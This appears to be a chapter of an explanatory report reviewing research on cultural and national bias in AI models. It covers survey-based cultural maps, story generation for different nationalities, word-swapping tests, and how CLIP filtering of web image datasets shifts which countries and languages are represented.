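| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
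| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

For GPT-4o, the distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and the distances to Luxembourg, Andorra, Switzerland and Taiwan also increased substantially. The average distance was still 1.57, about the same as between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay.

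GPT-4o's default answers were within 0.20 units of Finland's, but its answers as a Finn were 2.43 units away. By the triangle inequality, naming Finland moved the answers by at least 2.43 − 0.20 = 2.23 units. A model's closeness to a country on the map is therefore poor evidence that it has learned much about that country. Later studies, such as *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), have tried country instructions on newer models and with many more questions.

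### Newer models and changing countries

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 40 countries, each surveyed at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. They asked each model what share of the population would choose each option, rather than asking for a single answer. They computed the two axes as plain averages of the standardised answers, a simpler method than the earlier study's, so distances in the two studies can't be compared. On their map, countries lie an average of 0.40 units from the centre.

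When the prompt named a country, the models came fairly close to its most recent survey position. The average distance was 0.153 for Gemini, 0.177 for Claude, 0.193 for GPT and 0.238 for Qwen. When the prompt named no country, the average distance was 0.49 to 0.62. Some distance is unavoidable, because no single default answer can be close to 40 different countries. But a plain world average, at the exact centre of the map, would have been only about 0.40 away on average, closer than the default of any of the four models.

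Accuracy depended more on the country than on the model. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors. Even with the country named, three of the four models still gave countries slightly more self-expressive values than the survey had found.

Daryani and colleagues also compared models' portrayals of countries with survey waves from different years. When the prompt gave no year, the best-matching wave was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude. Stating the year of the latest survey in the prompt made almost no difference.

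These lags probably overstate how outdated the models are. The best match can be older than the latest survey but never newer, so random errors can only increase the lag. If a model's answers matched one of a country's three surveys by chance, the average lag would be at least one wave, compared with the measured lags of 0.67 to 0.97 waves. Averaged over all countries, the latest wave fit every model best, so the models' answers do not simply reflect older values.

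The evidence that models understate change is stronger. Ten countries, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, had moved steadily in one direction across the map. When Daryani and colleagues named the survey years in the prompt, the models reproduced 45% to 68% of that movement for the median country, depending on the model. But in four countries that had hardly changed, such as Russia and Colombia, every model showed more movement than the survey did.

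Most countries in the sample moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model that portrayed every society as modernising could get the direction right for most of them. To test for this, the team compared each change in a model's version of a country's history with the real change over the same years and with real changes from other years. If the model captured the timing of a country's changes, the same-year comparison should fit better. Only Gemini passed this test in every version of the analysis.

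Reversals are harder to reproduce because following the general trend gives the wrong answer. In Indonesia, India, Jordan, Japan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, values had moved one way and then sharply back. Across these six countries, the four models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases: GPT for Japan and Indonesia, Claude for Japan and Gemini for Jordan. Claude also showed a reversal in Zimbabwe at the right time, but it was only 19% as large as the real one.

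### Everyday norms

Answers to the map questions are among the most widely published survey results, which may make them unusually easy for a model to estimate. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used newer data on more ordinary matters. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 15 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting or reading a newspaper, for how appropriate they are in each of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated each society's average rating.

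The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. They also poorly predicted which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. The predictions were better for kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences in these behaviours, and worst for ordinary activities such as talking. Prompts in the local language helped a little. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but no model reproduced the difference, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

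In the study by Daryani and colleagues, by contrast, the models mostly placed countries about as far apart on the cultural map as they really are. One likely reason for the difference is that models can learn from their training text how religious Jordanians say they are, but far fewer people have written about how Jordanians feel about reading a newspaper at a party. If so, good results on the map overstate what models know about daily life.

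Eriksson and colleagues also tested the models without naming a society. In three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to the same model's ratings for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers compared the defaults with people's actual answers, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th out of 90 societies. So the defaults for everyday norms do look American, as they do in pictures, but they are closer to the models' ratings for the United States than to Americans' own answers.

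### Personal advice

Users ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them to fill in questionnaires. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage, ageing parents and a manager who is making a mistake. The prompts represented users from ten countries. The American prompts were in English and named no country. For each of the other nine countries, there were three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. Two other language models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata subtracted a benchmark for each country, taken from the World Values Survey.

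The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan it was −0.43, which would mean that the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than they are. The gaps were largest for dilemmas about marriage and women's careers. When users wanted to challenge a manager, the models were slightly more deferential than the benchmark.

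The benchmark is the weak part of the study. Each dilemma is tied to a single survey question, and the one about arranged marriage, for instance, is compared with attitudes to divorce. Japan's benchmark is 5.00, the top of the scale, for four of the ten dilemmas, so advice to Japanese users could only match it or fall below it. Nigeria's is 1.00, the bottom of the scale, for the two marriage dilemmas, so advice to Nigerian users could only match or exceed it. Jeripity Venkata explains such values as national averages at the very end of the survey's answer scale, but an average can only be that extreme if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. The benchmarks more likely show how countries compare with each other, in which case a gap of zero between advice and benchmark would not mean that the advice fits local values.

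The raw scores are easier to interpret. Advice to American users averaged 4.23. Advice to Japanese users averaged between 3.50 and 3.90, depending on the version of the prompt. That is still on the individualist side of the midpoint, which makes the Japanese reversal doubtful. The average for Indian users was close to 3, so the models did adapt their advice, substantially in India's case. The general lean towards individualism holds without the benchmark, but its size is uncertain because the two scoring models may share it. Several dilemmas would also draw individualist advice in any country, since the user has already said what she wants ("I do not want to give up my career").

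### Political neutrality in sixteen languages

The advice study found no consistent effect of language. Compared with English prompts that named the same country, prompts in the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, with no clear effect on GPT-5.4. A much larger study, *Clash of Languages* (2026) by Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, collected about 74,000 passages from 11 models on 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. A simple classifier learned to distinguish the passages in favour from those against, then placed the responses to the neutral request on the line between them. The average placement of these responses is the model's neutral point for that topic in that language.

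Language was linked to 62% of the systematic variation in these neutral points, and the choice of model to 12%. A French user will therefore usually see less change from switching to another company's model than from switching to Thai. But systematic variation was only 12% of the total, so language accounts for about 7% of all the variation. The other 88% of the total came from differences between prompts within the same language and topic.

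The language effect also doesn't seem to reflect national culture. It was almost entirely specific to topics, so no language was consistently more favourable to the proposed positions. Neither cultural values nor a well-known division of the world into civilisations matched the pattern better than chance. Someone who writes in Arabic gets a somewhat different "neutral" text, but there is no evidence that it is closer to what Arabic speakers think. Translation may explain part of the difference, because replacing one word with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral point more than half as far as changing the language did.

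### How reliable is a position on the map?

Sensitivity to wording is a problem for all survey-based tests. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time survey questions with the answer options in reverse order, or asked them to reply with a number instead of the full text of an option. Neither change affects the meaning of the question, but the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the same data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

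They also told the models to answer as people from 15 countries, and divided the average distance between models and people by the average distance between people of different countries. A ratio below 1 would mean that the models were a better guide to a country's people than people from the other countries in the sample. The ratio was 6.14 with a standard instruction and 1.94 with an automatically optimised prompt. So Brazilians' answers would have predicted Indonesians' answers better than a model told to answer as an Indonesian. The better results in Daryani and colleagues' study may come from newer models, or from asking for percentages instead of one answer.

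Khan and colleagues also tested a widely discussed finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. They could reproduce a ranking of countries when the model had to choose between lives in two countries, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. They conclude only that testing with one format is not enough.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, applied a similar check to the cultural map itself, with 12 models. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

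NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instruction, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 valid model-question pairs (42%). Answers were least reliable on abortion. Larger models were not always more stable. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on none for the small Qwen2.5-3B.

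σ_culture is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers, so despite its name it doesn't measure differences between countries. Suppose that on a ten-point question a model's noise is 0.8 points, and the standard deviation is 0.5 among the models' averages and 2 among countries' averages. The ratio of noise to σ_culture is 1.6, which counts as a failure, although the noise is less than half the spread between countries. A high ratio means that one round of questions can't reliably distinguish a model from other models, but the model may still be distinguishable from Jordan. Averaging over many wordings, as Tao and colleagues did, also removes some of the noise.

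Averaging results across different wordings can't remove the effect of tone if all the wordings have the same tone. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, which Nguyen and Ahmad describe as comparable to distances between real countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11 units.

### The lean and the coordinates

The broad lean remains after these checks. Ten of Nguyen and Ahmad's models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and with the neutral tone all ten, including four developed in China, were in its self-expressive half. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) told five other models to answer as accountants, nurses and members of over 200 other occupations, and most answers stayed in the Western part of the map. Both studies used English prompts, so the language could contribute to the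 lean.

Wightman and colleagues found the same pattern with a different survey, comparing ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models' answers agreed more with those of people in western Europe than in eastern Europe, and more with those of richer and better educated people. A respondent's country alone explained about as much of the variation in agreement as 15 personal characteristics together, and the two combined explained considerably more. Calling a model's values "Western" is therefore incomplete, since a poor Dutch person with little schooling may find them less familiar than a Dutch graduate does. Models can also understate differences among people within a country. According to *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), they do this more for non-Western countries, and further training can make it worse.

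A model's exact place on the map is much less certain. Using the same neutral prompts, Nguyen and Ahmad found GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about three units apart. Two of their 12 models had no position because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused those on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. These are among the questions on which countries differ most, so safety training can remove the answers needed to place a model.

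Even when a model's position is stable, the nearest country may still be far away. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents on ten basic values, such as tradition, power and self-direction. The models formed a tight cluster at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

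## How do language models write about different nations?

A request for a story leaves nearly everything open, including the characters' names, what they want and how the story ends. Free text can therefore reveal habits that survey questions with a few fixed answers can't. It is also harder to score, because no survey records which plots or adjectives the people of a country would have chosen.

### One plot for 236 countries

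For their paper *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) used GPT-4o-mini in January 2025 to generate 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country or territory. They included "potential" because the model often summarised existing novels in early tests that left it out. They counted words in all the stories, read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli ones closely, and sampled stories from many other countries.

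Most of the stories the researchers read had the same plot. A heroine lives in or returns to a small town or village where people have lost touch with their traditions, or where a drought or a developer threatens the community. She organises a festival or other event, the neighbours rediscover their heritage, and the community recovers. The stories contain almost no romance. In one Ghanaian story, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old ways, and the heroine teaches everyone the traditional dances. Some Indian heroines leave their village to get an education, but many come back.

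The setting and symbols differ between countries. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles beginning "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines". The American heroine comes home from Chicago or New York to a small town with a disused station, and nothing supernatural happens. The Norwegian heroine, usually called Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin, walks into the forest and meets a guardian spirit, who warns her that the village and nature are out of balance. Both heroines then usually rally the community.

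Rettberg and Wigers, who work in Bergen, point out that Freya is a very rare name in Norway today and that deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords. The plot also differs from those of the best-known Norwegian folktales, in which a young man called Askeladden leaves home, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

The stories also soften real conflicts. Palestinian and Israeli stories both rely heavily on olive trees. In one Palestinian story, Israeli soldiers attack a group of young men, and the village responds with marches, tree planting and a festival. The Israeli stories keep the war in the background, and their villains are masked individuals or developers who want to build hotels on an olive grove. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that this blandness comes partly from removing violent text from the training data and partly from later safety training.

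Rettberg and Wigers also suspect that the shared plot is American. It resembles Hallmark Channel television films, without the romance. The New York Times analysed 424 of these films and found that in 40% the heroine returns to the small town where she grew up. But reviving village traditions is hardly unique to American stories, and Rettberg and Wigers did not compare the output with stories written by people in each country. They acknowledge that the prompt may also contribute. A request for "a Norwegian story" could easily suggest that the story should be about being Norwegian.

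### How much changes with the nationality?

*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) looks for a shared template in children's stories that five models wrote on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption, for 193 nationalities. The researchers trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the text. It was nearly always right for GPT-4o-mini's stories, with an F1 score of 0.968 (1 is perfect). The researchers then removed words, starting with those most strongly associated with each nationality. After they removed 11% of the vocabulary, the classifier did no better than guessing. For the other models, this took removing between 9% and 17%.

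This is weaker evidence of a template than it seems. The classifier was trained on complete stories, so it may have relied on names and places and failed without them even where the plots still differed. The list of removed words was also long, at 11% of all the different words in about 120,000 stories.

The team's second test is more informative. It compares the text that remains by listing every sequence of four words in each of two stories:

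J = (sequences found in both stories) / (sequences found in either story)

For GPT-4o-mini, two stories on the same topic for different nationalities had an average J of 0.016 before the removal and 0.021 after it. Two stories for the same nationality averaged 0.022 before and 0.025 after. An overlap of about 2% means the model was not filling in the blanks of one fixed text. But after the removal, stories for different nationalities overlapped 83% as much as stories for the same one, so nationality made little further difference to the wording. Some phrases appeared for almost every nationality. For example, "there lived a young boy named" appeared in stories for all 193, followed by Timmy, Liwei, Julien or Arjun.

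Bhatt and colleagues also report that in 19 countries, mostly in the Global South, the stereotypes among the distinguishing words were offensive on average. The evidence for this is limited, because recorded stereotypes made up less than 2% of the distinguishing words for every country in GPT-4o-mini's stories. The ten highest offensiveness scores are all multiples of one third, such as 3.667 for Tunisia and Syria, as they would be if each score came from a single word rated by three people.

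Some of the sameness has nothing to do with nationality. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum. The models' stories resembled each other more than the human ones did, and the most advanced models converged on a generic narrative. Telling the models what to avoid, or making their word choices more random, did little to reduce the similarity. A model with only a few plots will reuse them in stories about Ghana and Norway, whatever it has learned about either country.

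A model can answer questions about a culture's customs correctly and still get those customs wrong in a story. For *TALES* (2025), 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages in India checked stories that six models wrote in English and 13 Indian languages about places the reviewers knew well. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, reports that 88% of these stories contained at least one misrepresentation, although in English the models correctly answered about 77% of direct questions on the same cultural content.

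Rathore's own test was much smaller. He had Claude Sonnet and Gemini write 54 texts in three Indian traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. On average, the texts resembled genuine works from their own tradition more than those from the other two, so the models distinguished between the traditions. By his measure, prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced less faithful texts than English prompts did. But he compared everything with English translations, using a tool designed mainly for English, so the tool may account for much of the drop.

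### Swapping one item for another

Researchers can avoid judging whole stories by testing a single word. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, collected 628 sentences from Arabic posts on Twitter and replaced a name, dish, drink, place or similar item in each with a gap. In 250 of the sentences, the context calls for an Arab item, as when someone praises their own Arab cooking and adds "today I made" followed by the gap. The team put Arab and Western items into the same gap and compared the probabilities that a model gave them. The Cultural Bias Score is the share of pairs in which the Western item is more probable:

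CBS = 100% × (pairs in which the Western item is more probable) / (all Arab–Western pairs)

The rest of the sentence stays the same, so any difference must come from the item. A good model should score close to 0% on sentences that call for an Arab item. The 16 models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several trained only on Arabic, mostly scored between 40% and 60% on these sentences, about the same as on sentences that suited either culture.

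A model choosing at random would score 50%, so this result mainly shows that the models made little use of the Arab context, though Naous and colleagues describe it as a preference for Western items. The score is also a poor guide to what a model would write. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to kabsa, a rice dish, 1% to each of four other Arab dishes, and 7% to each of five Western dishes. The Western dish is more probable in 20 of the 25 pairs, a score of 80%, yet the model would write an Arab dish 64% of the time. GPT-type models also processed only the words before the gap, so they couldn't use any clue after it.

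In a second test, the same team asked models in Arabic to write stories about characters with Arab or Western names, then compared the adjectives used for each group. "Poor" was more typical of the Arab characters in every model's stories, and "wealthy" was more typical of the Western ones. Many Arab characters came from "a poor and modest family". The prompt contained nothing about money, so the name alone must have made the difference.

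*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the swapping test to nine Asian languages, including Hindi, Urdu, Korean and Vietnamese, and to four newer open models. Even in sentences that called for a local item, the models gave the Western one a higher probability in 30% to 40% of cases, which is better than chance but still a high error rate. The difference between this result and the earlier one isn't evidence of progress, because the languages, items and models all differ.

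### How models describe marked groups

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, used prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 2,700 of these self-descriptions, covering five ethnic groups and three genders. The team then looked for words that distinguished each marked group from the group they had chosen as the norm, white people or men. For each word they calculated

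z = (ln odds in the marked group − ln odds in the norm group) / standard error

The odds compare how often the word appears with how often any other word does. Suppose "heritage" appears 60 times in 10,000 words about one group and 10 times in 10,000 words about the other. Leaving aside a correction for rare words, the difference in log odds is about 1.8 and its standard error 0.34, so z is 5.3. The team counted a word as distinctive if z was above 1.96. Here are some of the words they found:

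| Group in the prompt | Distinctive words |
|---|---|
| White | blue, fair, blonde, freckles |
| Asian | almond-shaped, petite, silky, delicate |
| Middle-Eastern | headscarf, traditional, religious, flowing |
| Latino or Latina | vibrant, passionate, heritage, dancing |
| Black | strength, resilience, community, crown |

None of the distinctive words was negative by a standard measure of sentiment, so a filter for insults would not have flagged them. The distinctive words for white characters described hair and eye colour, while those for several other groups included "culture" and "heritage". In stories by the same models, words typical of the unmarked groups included "town" and "shop", and words typical of Asian characters included "martial arts".

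The generated descriptions also contained more words from existing lists of racial stereotypes than descriptions that people in the United States wrote for the same prompt. But these lists can be misleading. For example, GPT-3.5 used words from the list for Black people, such as "tall" and "athletic", more often to describe white people than Black people.

The groups in this study are American ethnic categories, and "Middle-Eastern" covers many nations. The method also can't show which group a model treats as the norm, because the researchers choose the norm in advance and every prompt names a group, even when that group is "white". Showing a default requires prompts that leave identity open. Professional writers used such prompts when they tried the writing tool described in *Fabula* (2026). One deliberately gave no clues about the characters and got people who were "white and middle class",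 and another complained about Western names. These are individual impressions, not counts, but the larger studies mostly leave out this kind of request.

### Cities with culture and cities with an economy

In their study of cultural erasure, Qadri and colleagues used PaLM, a Google model from 2022, to generate 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities. Raters in India marked the themes in each description. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most often were in Western countries, and nine of the ten with the fewest mentions were in Africa or Asia. The pattern was roughly reversed for the economy, with seven of the ten cities with the most mentions in Africa or Asia.

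The researchers see this as reflecting an old division between a North that has civilisation and a South that needs development. However, the contrast comes from comparing continents, and the African descriptions mentioned culture slightly more often than the economy (21.4% against 20.0%). The raters also recorded only whether a theme was present, so a city could get many mentions of culture and still come across as a cliché.

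The travel recommendations in the same study left out much of Africa and also tied regions to particular interests. The later model PaLM 2 suggested European cities for art, museums and architecture, but South Asian ones mostly for a spiritual journey. Varanasi, a Hindu pilgrimage city, accounted for 68% of the South Asian suggestions. Liu and colleagues note that the study identifies omission by ranking places or by a cut-off such as 10% of answers. Neither method establishes how often a model should recommend Central Asia to someone who likes museums.

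### Twenty million comparisons

The largest audit of this kind asked for no prose at all. From March to May 2025, Kerche, Zook and Graham, in *The silicon gaze*, sent GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" They covered 311 topics, from bread to intelligence, and compared 197 countries as well as selected states, cities and neighbourhoods. The model had to choose one place and give only its name. Because it sometimes favoured whichever place came first, they asked each question twice, with the order reversed:

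score = (rivals beaten both times) − (rivals lost to both times)

Each country is compared with 196 others, so its score can range from −196 to 196. France ranked first for bread and for artistic people. On where people are "smarter", high-income countries made up the top group, most African countries were in the lowest group, and Chad ranked last. Within Brazil, richer southern states such as São Paulo ranked above northern ones such as Amazonas. The researchers relate this to *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024), which found that models rated people in richer areas more favourably on subjective qualities such as attractiveness and intelligence.

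A country's rank doesn't measure how strongly the model favored or disfavored it. A country that narrowly lost every comparison would score −196, the same as one that lost every comparison by a wide margin. The forced choice also removes hedging that a user would normally see. When the researchers asked ChatGPT an open-ended question about the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria, although the countries it listed were all rich and mostly Western. Even when ChatGPT was told to choose, about 16% of the country comparisons ended in ties or refusals, most often on topics such as stupidity and ugliness. The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) presents the results as a finding about ChatGPT's answers, but most users never see such one-word answers.

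### Does free text lean the same way as survey answers?

Models' survey answers lean towards northern Europe and English-speaking countries. In free text, the lean varies with the task. Rankings of intelligence favour rich countries, but Iran came first for poetry, Costa Rica came first for "better vibes", and Brazil and Nigeria ranked high for music. In PaLM 2's travel answers, East Asia appeared 41% of the time and North America 22%. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared models' default metaphors, written with no culture named, with those they wrote for the United States and other countries. For time and death, the defaults were closer to the American metaphors than to those of some other countries. For family there was no clear lean, and for success and freedom the defaults were sometimes closer to another country's metaphors.

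A high rank for Nigerian music may still reflect a Western viewpoint, since it may match what foreigners like to say about Nigeria. The same could be true of the Norwegian spirits and fjords. Readers from those countries can notice this when a count of which countries a model favours would miss it.

Most of this evidence comes from old or small models. Nobody appears to have repeated the 236-country stories, the Arabic swapping test, *Marked Personas* or the city descriptions on the leading models of late 2026. Bhatt and colleagues came closest to repeating the story study, but they again used GPT-4o-mini, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and three open models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models probably still reuse plots, based on D K and Hatzel's results, but they did not compare nationalities.

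Language models' stories and survey answers can even suggest opposite values. GPT-4o gave fairly secular survey answers, close to those of Finns. In stories by the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the heroines listen to their grandmothers, revive the harvest festival and stay in the village, even in the American stories. A reader would probably infer traditionalist values from this fiction, but the comparison is loose because the two models can differ considerably in their survey answers.

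## Which countries do the training images and texts come from?

The usual explanation for American-looking pictures is that the training data are mostly American. Researchers can partly check this, because the datasets behind the early versions of Stable Diffusion and some other open models are public. But counting the pictures by country is hard, since few web pictures carry a reliable record of where they were taken.

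### From a web page to a dataset

One caption in the public datasets reads "Four Bedroom House In Ntinda For Rent". Ntinda is a suburb of Kampala, Uganda. A picture like this must get through several steps before it can reach an image model. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps for LAION and DataComp, two large families of datasets.

Both start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The makers search the pages for images with alt text, a description in the page's code that screen readers read aloud to blind users. This text becomes the caption. Many website owners write alt text for search engines or leave it out. A survey of the million most popular home pages found no alt text for 22.1% of the images, so those images can't enter the datasets.

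The makers then download the pictures and, depending on the dataset, remove duplicates, very short captions or sexual content. LAION's makers also ran a language detector on the captions and put the images with English captions into a separate set, LAION-2B-en. Stable Diffusion 1.3 was trained only on this set, so its training data left out, for example, photos of houses in Lima with Spanish captions.

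The CLIP filter makes the largest cut. CLIP turns the picture and the caption into embeddings, and the pair stays in the dataset only if the two are similar enough:

cos(picture, caption) ≥ t

The threshold t was 0.3 for LAION-400M, an early set of 400 million pairs, and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. DataComp instead kept the best-scoring 30% of its 12.8 billion pairs, which put the threshold at 0.243 or 0.281, depending on the version of CLIP. Each dataset's makers chose the threshold that gave the best results on a set of tests, such as recognising objects in photographs, but did not check how it affected the mix of countries.

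### What the CLIP filter removes

Hong and colleagues repeated DataComp's filtering on a sample of 12.8 million pairs and compared the data before and after. They call the share of pairs that survive the pass rate. It was 30% overall by design, but 48% for English captions, which made up 35.5% of the unfiltered data. These figures are enough to work out what happened to the rest:

English share after filtering = 0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30 ≈ 57%

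Pass rate of all other languages together = (0.30 − 0.355 × 0.48) / 0.645 ≈ 20%

English therefore rose from about a third of the data to more than half, although nobody had set out to select English captions. The languages with the next highest pass rates included Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so an accurate caption in Thai can get a low score.

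Rarer languages tended to have lower pass rates. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification: a group that is already scarce in the raw data loses a larger share of its pairs than a common group does. The size of the effect follows from the two pass rates:

(A / B after filtering) = (A / B before filtering) × (pass rate of A / pass rate of B)

Among pictures with a single face, for example, a commercial face-recognition tool labelled 42% more as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. But filtering doesn't always remove a larger share of pictures from smaller groups. When the team sorted the same faces by apparent race, two thirds fell into the white group, yet pictures in the Black and Latino groups passed the filter more often than those in the white group. Pictures in the Asian group passed least often.

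The team compared regions by the country endings in web addresses, such as .de, and by server location. By both measures, pairs from Western countries mostly had higher pass rates. American and British news sites also did better than news sites from elsewhere. The regional gap was smaller for English captions alone, and some non-Western countries had high pass rates. Language therefore probably explains much of the regional gap, but not all of it.

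Websites in some countries may have poorer alt text, which the filter is meant to remove, so these results don't prove that CLIP scores a caption from Uganda lower than an equally good one from Ohio. The effect on the dataset is the same either way. The filter also favours stock photo sites, whose pass rate was 20 percentage points above that of the next category.

### Which countries the captions name

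In their 2026 caption study, Basu and colleagues examined the English captions that remain after these steps in three datasets: Re-LAION, a cleaned-up version of LAION; DataComp-1B; and Conceptual Captions 12M, which Google collected with its own crawler. They chose 20 things that exist nearly everywhere, including houses, kitchens, toilets, roads, lakes, shops, flags and wedding dresses. For each thing, they took up to a million captions containing the word from each dataset.

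It can be hard to tell which country a caption refers to, because "Cambridge" may be in England or Massachusetts, and "Buffalo" may be an animal. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out any place name in the caption. A program then looked up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places, and Gemini used these matches to choose the country. On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, the method had a precision of 0.91 (the share of its answers that were right) and a recall of 0.93 (the share of the right answers that it found). A separate classifier removed pictures that didn't show the thing in question, such as a portrait with "house" in the caption.

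The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place. All of Africa accounted for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. In Re-LAION, 15 countries made up 77.2%. Twelve of the top 15 countries were the same in all three datasets. Two of the datasets come from Common Crawl, so some overlap was to be expected, but Google's dataset is skewed toward the same countries.

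The number of captions per country correlated strongly with GDP (0.82). In Re-LAION, the correlation was only 0.22 with GDP per person and 0.26 with population, the two figures that multiply to give GDP. The high correlation with GDP alone probably means that a few very large economies, above all the United States, dominate the result. GDP may be a much poorer guide among smaller countries, so the team's conclusion that wealthier countries appear more often is too simple.

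The shares also depend heavily on the object. Among the Re-LAION images that could be located, North America supplied 68.8% of those of valleys and 57.2% of those of kitchens, while Asia supplied the most images of jewellery. For houses, Europe supplied 60.8% and North America 22.0%, and the correlation with GDP fell to 0.28. Property adverts may be the reason, since they nearly always name a town. One sample caption reads like a British estate agent's listing, for a "4 bed detached house" in Rochester.

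The United States may have a large share of the captions about houses partly because it has a lot of houses. The team therefore compared each country's share of the captions with its share of the actual objects, where they could find statistics. They counted a country as overrepresented if its share of the captions was at least 1.5 times its share of the objects, and as underrepresented if it was less than two thirds. On average across eight objects in Re-LAION, 33.8% of countries were underrepresented and 32.4% overrepresented. The United States was consistently overrepresented, and Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

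The number of households is a sensible benchmark for how many pictures of houses a country should have, and by that measure 47.5% of countries had too few. For mountains the team used a country's average elevation, which is less sensible because it implies that Bhutan should have more mountain pictures than the United States.

### Captions in other languages

The team also translated Spanish, Greek, Hindi and Japanese captions from Re-LAION into English and processed them in the same way. The table shows each continent's percentage of the captions that named a place.

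| Continent | English | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 40.9 | 47.4 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| South America | 1.6 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

South America's share is 16 times as high in Spanish as in English. Much of its absence from the English data therefore comes from selecting English captions rather than from a lack of pictures on the web. Africa's share stays below 4% in all five languages, but the team didn't test Arabic, French, Portuguese or Swahili, in which it would presumably be higher.

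Adding languages helps only if they have enough captions. For each language, the team left out objects with fewer than 1,000 captions. Greek had enough for 16 of the 20 objects. Hindi has many times as many speakers, but it had enough for only five: houses, hotels, bedrooms, apartments and roads.

A caption also names the place in the picture, which may not be where the photographer or the website comes from. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research that found web pictures of African countries often reflect a Western point of view. For example, photos from a safari company in London can add to Kenya's total without showing what Kenyans would photograph.

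### The captions that name no place

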